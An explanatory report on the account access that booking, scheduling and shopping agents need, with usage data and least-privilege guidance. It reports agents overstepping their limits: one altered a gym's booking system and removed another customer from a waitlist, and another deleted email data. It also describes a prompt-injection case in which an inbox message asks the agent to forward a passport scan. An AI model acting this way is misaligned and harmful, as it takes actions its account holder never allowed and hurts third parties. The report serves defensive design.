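# AI agents for booking, scheduling and shopping: the account access they need, the risks and the safeguards

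## What happens when an agent acts on someone's account

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to finish a task someone gave it. Companies offer agents as assistants that book travel, keep calendars, handle email and buy things. Nearly all of this work takes place inside accounts, such as a mailbox, a calendar, an airline profile or a shop login with a stored card. The account holder is the person whose account the agent acts on, and the service is the company or site that provides the account, such as an email provider, an airline or a shop.

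A language model on its own only produces text. When someone asks it for help with a trip, it lists steps and the person carries them out. Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that "you become its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email one by one. An agent with tools can take these steps itself. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as listing calendar events or sending a message.

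### The loop, on a conference trip

Suppose the account holder is going to a two-day conference in another city. They ask the agent to book a flight and hotel for no more than $900 in total, add the trip to their calendar and tell the organiser when they will arrive.

The software that runs the model passes it this request and a list of the available tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes. The model then outputs either a reply to the person or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with particular inputs. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then produces its next output. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also works this way. Its core is a loop that takes a user's input and has a model generate tool calls or responses, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex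 CLI Internals* (2026). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the cycle as plan, act, observe, adjust and repeat, until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input.

With made-up prices, the trip might go like this:

1. The model calls a tool that lists the events around the conference. The result shows a meeting until 4 p.m. the day before, so only evening flights will do.
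2. It searches flights and finds a return ticket for $380. It searches hotels, and the conference hotel costs $290 a night. Two nights bring the total to $960, which is too much. It searches again and finds a room nearby at $210 a night, for a total of $800.
3. It calls the booking tools and pays.
4. It adds the flights, the hotel and the conference sessions to the calendar.
5. It emails the organiser with the arrival time.

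The model generated the second hotel search from the results of the first, without anyone having programmed it, and a different price would have led to a different sequence of calls. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that someone has to grant it access before anyone knows which calls it will make.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is a ready-made link that gives an agent the tools for one service, such as a calendar. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how programs offer tools to agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 and later donated it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation.

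The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard has spread quickly. The project's July release notes report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories from November 2024 to February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

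In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application the account holder sees, such as a chat app. Inside the host, a client handles each connection to a server, which is the program that offers the tools. The MCP documentation gives an example similar to the conference trip, a $3,000 holiday in Barcelona. The model uses tools from three servers (travel, weather, and calendar with email) to search for flights and hotels, check the weather, make bookings, create the calendar event and send a confirmation.

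### Where the key sits

An access token is a revocable digital key that lets software use an account without the password. The usual way to get one is through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where an app requests access to someone's calendar. The account holder signs in and agrees, and an authorisation server issues the token. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the client then sends the token with the requests it makes on the account holder's behalf, and the MCP server accepts it. The model only has to output the tool call, so it doesn't need to see the token.

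The documentation on Model Context Protocol clients applies the same separation to other secrets. A server that needs a password or payment credentials must not request them through an ordinary form in the chat. It must send the person to a web address instead, so that the data never enters the text the model reads.

Access to an account often requires a second credential, because the token between the client and the MCP server does not by itself open the airline account behind that server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, pointed out that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that it often relied on custom code. Anyone who wants to know what an agent can reach therefore has to check the credentials held by both the connector and the assistant.

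Some agents click through websites in a browser where the account holder has already logged in, instead of using connectors or tokens. South observes that these agents bypass the controls built into a service's programming interface, and that the service can hardly tell their actions from the account holder's.

### Who can refuse

The first check on the payment in step 3 is the model itself, which might not make the call. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations rather than assume, which lowers the number of bad calls but guarantees nothing about a particular one. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's output should be an input to the decision about whether to allow an action, never the decision itself. They reason that a model's compliance is only probabilistic, that nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and that its refusals leave no audit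 record of a policy decision.

An instruction to the model has the same weakness, because it works only if the model complies. A model with the standing instruction "never spend more than $900" will probably comply, but a runtime policy enforces the limit even if it doesn't. A runtime policy is a rule that software outside the model enforces by allowing or blocking each tool call as the model makes it. In this example, the software adds up the prices and blocks any payment that would break the limit.

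The software that runs the model can also stop for a confirmation, a pause in which the agent asks the account holder to approve a particular action. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but in practice users can give that consent in advance. Anthropic's apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a person might let the agent read the calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends.

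The booking call then goes to the connector's server. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the server can reply that it needs input instead of carrying out the call. The client then asks the account holder and repeats the call with the answer. In the Barcelona example, the travel server requests input before booking, using a form that includes the trip summary and total price.

The service ultimately accepts or refuses the agent's request. It can reject a token that has expired, that the account holder has revoked, or that lacks the right scope (a named permission attached to the token, such as reading calendar events). It can also refuse for ordinary reasons, like a declined card or a full flight.

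Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between these checkpoints. A check close to the model has more context about the task but less power to enforce, while a check close to the service is hard to bypass but has little information about the task. With the $900 budget, for example, the airline receives a valid request for a $380 ticket, and the hotel receives a valid request for two nights at $290 each. Neither has grounds to refuse, but the trip comes to $960, so only a check with access to both payments can enforce the budget.

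### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that party may do this particular thing. South explains that when an agent makes the request, the service should know both which software is calling and which person it is acting for. Identifying both does not settle whether the action is authorised. A valid token shows that the email to the organiser comes from the account holder's assistant, but not that the account holder wanted that email sent, to that address, with those contents. Surapani and colleagues note that a permission to send email normally does not specify the recipient or the task.

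Delegation, in which the account holder passes some of their authority to the agent, lies between the two. On an ordinary website, a person delegates very little and does so through unambiguous acts, such as pressing a button marked "Pay $380". The instruction "Book my trip" states a goal and leaves the agent to work out which actions the goal allows. It does not specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable fare or move the 4 p.m. meeting to catch a cheaper flight, and no service can check an action against it.

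South reports that services often log an agent's request in the same way as the person's own, so nobody can later tell which of them acted. To fix this, South favours a token that identifies both the person who delegated and the agent that acted.

### Reading, writing and undoing

An agent's tools can either read an account without changing it or write to it, which changes something. The important question about a write is whether the account holder can undo it. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it without unreasonable expense or effort, such as sending a message or buying a non-refundable ticket.

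| Step of the trip | Reads or writes | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the calendar | Reads | Nothing to undo, but the contents are now in the text the model works from |
| Search flights and hotels | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| Pay for flight and hotel | Writes | Depends on the fare and the hotel's cancellation terms |
| Add the events | Writes | Easy, unless invitations have gone to other people |
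| Email the organiser | Writes | Impossible; a second email can only correct the first |

MCP has labels for some of the effects a tool can have. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March describes four, which indicate to the client whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. For a tool without labels, the standard's default is the worst case on all four. The label about repeats matters because if the connection drops during a booking and the software tries again, the account holder may end up with two tickets.

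The labels have two limits. First, they are only hints. A server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the standard tells clients not to trust labels from untrusted servers. Second, MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive". Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so an honest developer could label the sending tool non-destructive even though no one can recall the message. Whoever sets up an agent should judge whether each action is reversible rather than rely on the label.

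### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, a program that has authority is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from an incident that Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy*. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

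No permission check failed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was to replace bare file names with references that both identified the file and carried the user's own permission to write to it. A user without access to the billing file could not have supplied such a reference.

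An agent with access to a mailbox has the account holder's authority and reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that could have come from someone else. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in untrusted content and the agent follows them as if they came from the account holder. For example, an agent might open the inbox to look for an organiser's address and find a message asking it to forward the account holder's passport scan. If the agent complies, the email service receives a valid token and a well-formed request, so it sends the scan. The stranger who wrote the message doesn't need access to the mailbox.

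It is unclear how well Hardy's remedy would work for AI agents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they make no internal distinction between instructions and data. On this view, designers can make attacks less likely and less damaging but cannot remove the flaw. Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about designs in which each component holds only the narrow references it was given, though they found no agent framework that enforces this from end to end. Both positions support limiting what an agent can do for now, because nobody can be sure whose instructions it will follow.

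### Three sources of harm

Some harm comes from the agent's own mistakes, when it misreads the request or reaches the goal in a way the account holder would have rejected. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to a case that ABC News had reported in August. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer, who had no connection with the agent, from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

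Outsiders also cause harm by steering the agent. They have no access to the account, so they work through what the agent reads or the tools it uses, as with the passport scan.

The remaining risk comes from people who misuse an agent they are able to instruct, such as a thief who has taken over the account and has the assistant spend from the stored card, or an insider. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describes an agent with broad rights to install updates on a company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. This is another example of a confused deputy, but here the request comes through the agent's normal channel for instructions.

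Mistakes, injected instructions and misuse can all look the same to the airline or the email provider, which receives a valid token with a well-formed request, but they need different defences. A confirmation can catch a mistaken booking, and it can catch an injected instruction if the account holder reads it carefully. It does nothing against misuse when the person approving the action is the one misusing the agent.

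## Which everyday tasks people give to agents

People who have an agent mostly ask it to find and compare flights, hotels and products, and seldom ask it to pay for them. Booking a trip is still the usual example of what an agent can do. The MCP documentation uses a holiday in Barcelona, and Perplexity, the AI search company, lists booking flights and making purchases among its agent's uses. Email, calendars, shopping and travel also make up a smaller share of agents' work than one might expect from the advertising. The evidence comes from the products companies sell, the tools developers build and the requests people type.

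### What companies sell

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 102 products that companies market as AI agents. They found the products through a Google Cloud list of AI uses, the AI Agents Directory, the product site Product Hunt and their own web searches. They left out academic work and tools for specialists, such as the code editor Cursor, but included Lovable, which builds websites for people who can't program. Two of the researchers separately read the product descriptions and labelled what each agent does, then agreed on a common set of labels.

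One classification divides agents into three categories. Orchestration agents operate other software for the user, creation agents produce documents such as slides or websites, and insight agents find and analyse information. A product can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Capabilities, with the count for each |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | Automation 36, direct commands to software 18 |
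| Creation | Writing 25, websites and apps 3, audio 2, presentations 2, images 2 |
| Insight | Information retrieval 98, recommendations 44, data analysis 31, synthesis 17, evaluation 6, personalisation 2 |

Nearly every product retrieves information, but only about a third automate a task, which booking a trip requires. The counts don't measure popularity, since a product with few customers counts as much as Microsoft's Copilot. Many of the products, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, are for businesses, so the table describes the whole market better than it describes assistants for the home.

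Newer products are meant to keep working between requests. *Work Agents* (2026) describes Claude Duet, an experimental release from October 2026 that checks a person's connected applications, prepares briefings and continues tasks while the person is away. It notifies the person when it has finished or needs a decision.

### What developers build

Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public agent tools from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected the tools from 19,388 MCP servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a directory of such servers. A language model sorted the tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a mailbox. When 14 experts labelled samples of 100 tools each,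 they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which can operate a browser or a whole computer instead of a single service. These tools, which can work on the open web, grew from 41% to 50% of all downloads, and 94% of those downloads were action tools. A browser tool that can reach an airline's website can also reach any other site where the account holder has logged in.

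Very little of this activity involves errands. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein notes that software also ranks first in Anthropic's analysis of its own usage data. Business management, finance and customer service together make up 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

Stein found that the number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same project, reports a rise from 46 to over 1,200 by January 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency transfers, which may be impossible to reverse. The growth shows that developers want agents to be able to pay, but it is little evidence that people use agents for everyday purchases such as train tickets.

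The download figures count installations, not the calls an agent makes afterwards. They also leave out the ready-made connectors inside chat apps, which are the easiest way for most account holders to link a calendar. Stein accepts that the data may mainly show what developers are trying out, but that can still be a useful early sign. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own apps in April and August 2025.

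### What people asked the Comet agent to do

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines records of people's requests to the agent built into Comet, Perplexity's browser. The agent can click through websites and act on email and calendars. The study, by researchers at Harvard and Perplexity, covers the period from Comet's launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October.

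The researchers used records of all desktop users, covering hundreds of millions of requests, to measure how many people took up the agent and how heavily they used it. They compared occupations using a random sample of 100,000 users. To study tasks, they drew another random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent and classified every agent request those people made. They counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, which excluded ordinary web searches.

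Productivity was the largest topic, with 36% of requests, followed by learning and research with 21%. Coursework alone made up 13%. Email, calendars, account management, shopping and travel together made up about 31%. The table breaks these down. Its last two columns show percentages of each row's requests, which can add up to more than 100% because one request can contain several tasks.

| Kind of request | Share of all agent requests | Looking | Changing or committing |
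|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for goods | 8.9% | Search products 71.9% | Add to cart 19.8%, buy 5% or less |
| Account management | 7.4% | Summarise account information 24.0% | Manage settings or profiles 58.3%, register or log in 31.2% |
| Email | 5.7% | Search 49.1% | Write or edit 32.8%, delete or unsubscribe 30.6%, send 9.6% |
| Flights and other transport | 2.7% | Search 93.4% | Book 9.5% |
| Lodging | 1.8% | Search 92.9% | Book 5.5% |
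| Shopping for services | 1.0% | Search 54.5% | Buy 20.2% |
| Calendar | 0.9% | Search events 24.6% | Create or edit events 71.0% |
| Restaurants | 0.4% | Search 73.8% | Book 25.0% |

People asked the agent to search for flights and other transport about ten times as often as they asked it to book them. The ratio was about 17 to one for lodging and about three to one for restaurants. Requests to book transport, a room or a table together made up roughly 0.45% of all requests to the agent.

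People also asked agents to prepare emails more often than to send them, with requests to write or edit more than three times as common as requests to send. In most calendar requests, by contrast, people asked the agent to change something, but these tasks made up less than 1% of requests.

These figures describe an unusual group of people using one product, Comet. People who got it before its general release in October were about a third of its users but made about two thirds of the agent requests. In a later survey of early users, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older with a full-time job in technology. Yang and colleagues also left out business accounts and people who had opted out of having their data used for training.

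The labels are also imperfect. On 1,000 requests that people labelled by hand, the software chose the same topic 89% of the time and the same subtopic 83% of the time. When it got both right, it matched the tasks 81% of the time. The human annotators disagreed with one another on 370 of the requests, mostly because the quality of their labelling varied, and the research team then labelled those itself. Errors of this size make a figure such as 5.5% uncertain, but they could hardly explain the gap between 92.9% and 5.5%.

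A bigger limitation is that the data record only what people asked for. A request to book a flight counts as a booking task whether the agent bought the right ticket, bought the wrong one or got stuck on the payment page, so the 9.5% measures demand, not how well the agent books.

### Why people search more than they book

Some of this gap would exist without agents, because people look at many flights for each one they buy. Someone who asks the agent for five searches and then pays on the airline's own site adds five searches to the data and no booking. Yang and colleagues don't compare their figures with ordinary browsing, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from reluctance to let an agent pay.

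A request to an agent can stop short of a purchase. In an example from their paper, a user wants a cheap, late-night, direct return flight between Boston and San Diego for a conference. The agent looks up the conference dates, searches for flights and filters them by stops, time and price. It then tries other dates and finds that overnight flights a day earlier are much cheaper. Finally, it recommends flights and leaves the choice to the traveller.

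Besides reviewing products, Shome and colleagues also found direct evidence of reluctance when they watched 31 people use two agents, OpenAI's Operator and a rival called Manus. None had used an agent before. They were each given two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each task. The three tasks were planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. Participants made 20 attempts at the holiday task, which called for a three-day itinerary with flights, accommodation and activities.

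The researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be doable, but participants did better at planning the holiday than at the others. Many still wanted to pick the flights themselves. Their choice depended on frequent-flyer miles, the number of stops and the time of day, and they found it hard to explain the trade-offs in a prompt. One participant complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two. Another did not want to give it their Google account details.

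Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, so some people didn't notice it had failed. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and this error count is a poor guide to current agents. Users probably still have difficulty explaining their preferences, because even a more capable model can't take their frequent-flyer miles into account unless they mention them or give it access to the airline account.

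An agent that buys is also harder to build than one that only searches. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* sets out a plan for a shopping agent, which the consumer organisation is developing with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It rates researching a product as low in complexity, because the agent only reads and doesn't have to log in. Asking about an account is medium, because the agent needs secure access to customer data. Making a purchase is medium to high, because it involves financial risk, payment systems and identity checks. Returns are the hardest, because the agent has to work out whether the item qualifies, deal with both the shop and the delivery company, and check that the refund arrives.

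How easily people can undo an action seems to explain only some of the remaining differences. People most freely requested calendar entries, which an account holder can delete in seconds, and restaurant bookings, which are usually free to cancel. But lodging had the lowest booking share of the three travel categories, even though many hotels offer free cancellation. Price may matter as much as reversibility, or people may just want to look at the photographs before they choose a room.

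### What changed in 2026

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run between April and July, of 289 US adults with experience of AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area by how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51.

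Even for travel, only 21.1% of answers favoured handing over the entire task. Many respondents described an AI that would both act independently and give help or advice. For appointment scheduling, one person wanted the AI to find and coordinate times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for this kind of limited autonomy, but only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly said the user should be able to review, approve or overrule the AI's decisions. Respondents weren't asked directly about approval, so some may have taken it for granted.

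These answers describe what people would like agents to do, and the survey's wording encouraged them to wish for more. It asked them to suppose that an AI system "could do this task for you completely", so they didn't have to consider whether a real agent would be competent enough to use their credit card. The median amount respondents would pay for the help was also low, at $5 for a travel task compared with $15 for a workplace task.

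In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who worked with a general-purpose agent were happy to give it wide autonomy to retrieve files and make plans, but they wanted to confirm before it sent an email. This fits the Comet figures, where requests to write or edit an email far outnumbered requests to send one.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's Codex, which people now use to draft documents and analyse data as well as to write software. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, from a small base. Growth was fastest among people who aren't developers, though software remained the main use. Fewer than 1% of active ChatGPT or Codex users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations.

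The 1% figure understates how many people use agents at home, because ChatGPT itself can browse the web and run code. In one week in June, 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges used at least one external tool. Many of those were probably simple lookups, so the share of people who delegate errands is somewhere between the two figures. Johnston and colleagues do not estimate it.

In *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, June 2026), a technology journalist describes using Codex and Claude Code to fill out expense reports, sort email, book hair appointments and report parcels stolen from an apartment lobby. These are small, repetitive chores, and a mistake in most of them would be easy to fix.

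*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), the Comet team's follow-up, examines how agents change office and research work rather than errands. It compares Perplexity's search product with Computer, the company's newer agent. More people use agents than in 2025, and they come from a wider range of jobs. But the surveys and counts of Codex users don't measure bookings, so they don't show whether people now let agents pay for travel more often than Comet's users did.

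### Why the most cited tasks are not the most used

People most often say they want to hand over travel and communication tasks, and travel is also a popular choice for demonstrations. In the usage data, however, the most common tasks are software work, documents, coursework, research and product searches. One reason for the difference is that most people write documents every week but travel only a few times a year, so travel would be a small part of an agent's work even if it handled every trip.

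The Comet data suggest that people also use travel tasks to try out an agent. Travel made up a larger share of users' first requests than of their requests overall, and it was the topic they were least likely to stay with from one request to the next. The shares for work, learning and job searches grew over time. Shome and colleagues chose a holiday for their experiment because nearly everyone has planned one and cares how it turns out, which also makes holiday planning a good way to advertise agents.

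The sources also cover different people. Download records lean heavily towards developers and Comet's records towards enthusiasts, while survey answers lean towards whatever respondents can imagine wanting. Software's lead would probably shrink if the count included every calendar connector in every chat app.

For the conference trip, this suggests splitting "book my trip" into several tasks and deciding on each one. Searching for flights and hotels is already the most common use of agents in travel, and a poor result means little more than searching again. Adding the sessions to the calendar is also a common calendar request and is easy to reverse. Paying $800 and emailing the organiser are less common requests, and mistakes there are harder to fix. The account holder can still give both to the agent, but should list them as separate tasks because each requires access that a flight search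 does not.

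## Listing the access a task needs and choosing how to connect

Before connecting an agent to anything, someone should list the operations the task requires. An operation is one thing the agent reads or changes in one place, such as reading Thursday's calendar events or sending an email to the organiser. With this list, they can apply least privilege, the rule that software should hold only the permissions its task needs. The agent doesn't need any permission that matches no operation on the list.

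*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes a user called Alice who asks an assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant has to read her calendar, read the weather forecast, search a map for parks, book a picnic spot and add the event to her calendar. Only the last two steps change anything. The map search also uses Alice's past preferences, so the assistant needs access to her profile, which she may not have thought of when she made the request.

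In this example, the assistant starts work on Monday and asks on Tuesday afternoon for permission to book. Alice receives a prompt that names two permissions but doesn't mention the picnic. Chen and colleagues call this "context collapse" and warn that she may be unable to tell the request from a phishing attempt. If she has a list from Monday of the access the task needs, she can at least check the request against it.

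The easiest way to write the list is to start from the finished result. For each thing that should exist at the end, such as a ticket or a sent message, the list should include the change that creates it and the account where that change happens. It should also include the facts the agent needs to make the change and where the agent would find them. Looking up these facts often requires the broadest permissions, so the last step is to check whether the account holder could supply them instead. Typing in an email address takes a few seconds and may avoid opening ten years of correspondence to the agent.

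The table does this for seven common tasks. Services differ, so the entries are a starting point.

| Task | Must read | Must change | Account or credential | Other data exposed | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Busy times, sometimes event details | Events, invitations | Calendar account | Guests' names, medical appointments, meeting links | Easy for a private entry; guests have already seen an invitation |
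| Email | Messages relevant to the task | Drafts, sent messages, deletions | Mailbox | Login codes, password-reset links, other people's messages | Easy for a draft; possible for a time after a deletion; impossible after sending |
| Travel booking | Fares, rooms, dates | Reservation, payment | Airline or hotel login, or guest checkout | Passport details, past trips, stored cards | Depends on the fare and cancellation terms |
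| Restaurant booking | Free tables | Reservation, sometimes a deposit | Booking-site login, or a name and phone number | Past bookings, dietary notes | Usually free until a deadline |
| Shopping | Products, prices, delivery times | Basket, order | Shop login, or guest checkout | Order history, home address, stored cards | Easy before dispatch; afterwards requires a return |
| Account settings | Current settings | Preferences, subscriptions, security details | Full login, often with a second check | Everything in the profile | Easy for a preference; hard if the change locks the account holder out |
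| Banking | Balances, transactions | Transfers, saved payees | Bank login with a second check, or read-only data access | Salary, debts, health and location clues | Easy for a saved payee; a completed transfer may be unrecoverable |

Email deserves the most caution, because other services send their login codes and password-reset links there. An agent that can read the mailbox could take over accounts that aren't on the list, for example by requesting a new password for a shop and opening the link that arrives.

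Access to account settings can allow both trivial and serious changes. An agent that can turn off a newsletter may also be able to change the recovery address or add a forwarding rule, which sends a copy of every new message to another address. That rule would keep working after the account holder disconnected the agent. For banking, permission to read transactions should be separate from permission to move money, because an agent that only helps with a budget needs only the first.

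Some of the exposed data describes people other than the account holder. Chen and colleagues use the term "data subject" for a person the data describes who has no part in granting access to it. Examples include a colleague named in a calendar invitation and anyone who has emailed the account holder. The account holder can agree to let the agent read these messages, but the people who wrote them usually don't know about it.

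### The conference trip as a list

For the two-day conference, the list has seven operations:

1. Read when the account holder is busy, from the day before the conference to the day after.
2. Read the session times on the conference's public website.
3. Search for flights and hotels on public pages.
4. Buy the return flight, using the traveller's name, date of birth and contact details, and a means of payment.
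5. Reserve the hotel, using a name, an email address and a means of payment.
6. Create calendar entries for the flights, hotel and sessions.
7. Send one email to the organiser with the arrival time.

The agent doesn't need to read the mailbox, because the account holder can type in the organiser's address, and the airline and hotel normally show the booking reference numbers on the last page of the checkout. Not giving the agent this access also closes the route used by the passport-scan attack described earlier, which began when the agent searched the inbox for the organiser's address.

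Calendar access can also be narrowed. To rule out morning flights, the agent needs to know that the account holder is busy until 4 p.m., but not who the meeting is with or what it is about. Some calendar services offer busy times as a separate permission. The agent also needs to create entries but not move existing ones, and a service may not separate those two permissions. If it doesn't, the agent will have more access than the list calls for, but the account holder will know about the excess and may be able to block it with a rule outside the service.

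An airline login is optional unless the traveller wants to spend frequent-flyer miles. Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study cared about their miles, but many airlines accept the membership number in an ordinary booking form, so the traveller can earn miles without exposing past trips and stored cards to the agent.

### Connectors and access tokens

The list determines what the agent should be able to do. How closely its real access matches the list depends on the connection.

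To set up a connector, the account holder chooses a service in the assistant's settings, signs in to it and approves the scopes for the access token. An agent with a read-only calendar token can't delete a meeting, whatever the model outputs.

The agent can perform only operations that the token covers and the connector has tools for. This makes a connector the most precise of the common ways to connect, though how precise depends on the scopes the service offers. Chen and colleagues point out that a standard scope is all or nothing. For instance, it can permit downloads but can't limit them to 100 an hour. The assistant can add finer controls, as Anthropic's apps do by letting users block individual actions.

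The main drawback is that the service has to provide a programming interface and let the assistant use it. A small hotel may have only a website.

### A browser that is already logged in

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each later request so that the person doesn't have to log in again. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the account holder's. The agent can then open the order history, saved addresses and most settings, and it can do the same on every other site where the browser is still logged in. Tools that can work on the open web, many of them browser tools, made up half the downloads in the UK AI Security Institute's count.

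Perplexity's Comet stores website logins on the user's computer and uses them to make purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. After login, when the user asks for a product, Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Anything visible in those screenshots, such as a home address, therefore leaves the user's computer.

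The site has not issued a scoped token, so it cannot limit the agent to part of the account. The limits have to come from the browser or the company that makes the agent. A simple precaution is to create a separate browser profile for the agent and log in only to the sites on the list.

Meta has built a more elaborate control into Muse, the personal agent it released in September 2026. Muse runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud, alongside a second agent called Sentinel. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the person for permission when necessary. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* adds that Sentinel distinguishes reading from writing and grants permissions for a limited time. That distinction is harder to make on a website than with a connector,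 because the same kind of click can open a page or place an order. Meta's account describes the intended design, so an account holder can't tell from it how often Sentinel gets that judgement wrong.

An agent acting as the account holder can also get that person into trouble. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a research assistant uses Charlie's subscription to download hundreds of academic papers. The database wrongly classifies the activity as an attack and locks the account, so Charlie loses access too.

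### Control of the whole computer

Some agents can operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. Others run commands directly. Either way, the agent may be able to reach every file and program its user can open, including the logged-in browser, the mail program and an unlocked password manager. Such broad access makes sense for jobs that involve local files or a program with no web version, but nothing on the trip's list requires it.

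Operating systems can confine a program to certain folders, but it is difficult to match these permissions to a task. Chen and colleagues describe a user, Diana, who asks an agent to clean up the downloads folder. The agent needs to read and delete files in that folder, but in trying to be helpful it might also clear system-wide caches. No standard method turns Diana's request into permission for that folder alone. Developers often install the agent with broad, permanent rights instead, which gives it far more access than the task needs.

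According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Summer Yue, who works at Meta, reported on the social network X that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted data after getting access to email.

A safer arrangement is to give the agent a computer with little on it. This can be a separate user account on the same machine, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program) or a machine in the cloud, which is what Muse uses. The agent can still do anything on its own machine, but the account holder decides which files and logins to put there.

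### A shared password

A password gives an agent access to the entire account, including the page for changing the password. If the account holder uses the same password elsewhere, the agent can get into those accounts too. A correct password doesn't indicate to the service that the account holder meant to allow only a restaurant booking.

Typing the password into the chat is the worst way to share it. The password becomes part of the text the model works from, so a hostile web page might cause the agent to repeat it, and it may remain in the saved conversation. Meta reports that Muse keeps credentials in separate storage and can use them without seeing them, even when the person types a password into Muse's browser. This should make the password harder to steal through the model, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can do once it has logged in.

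The account holder also has to trust the company that stores the password. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer argued that Comet's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security. The letter gives one side of a legal dispute, but anyone can check an agent's terms for both points before handing over a password.

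### A separate account for the agent

The account holder can instead give the agent its own account, as they might for a human assistant. For scheduling, they create a calendar account for the agent and share their calendar with it through the normal sharing settings, perhaps showing only busy times. For email, the agent writes from its own address. It can read what people send to that address and what the account holder forwards, but not the rest of the personal mailbox. The service's records also show whether the agent or the account holder acted.

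This works less well for purchases, because the order belongs to whichever account placed it. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' Amazon orders through a small number of accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba writes that this broke the terms of Amazon's Prime membership and risked making it hard for customers to return products. Perplexity agreed to stop. A second account owned by the customer would avoid some of these problems, since the customer could log in and arrange the return, but the service may not allow second or automated accounts.

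### Disconnecting, login codes and redesigned sites

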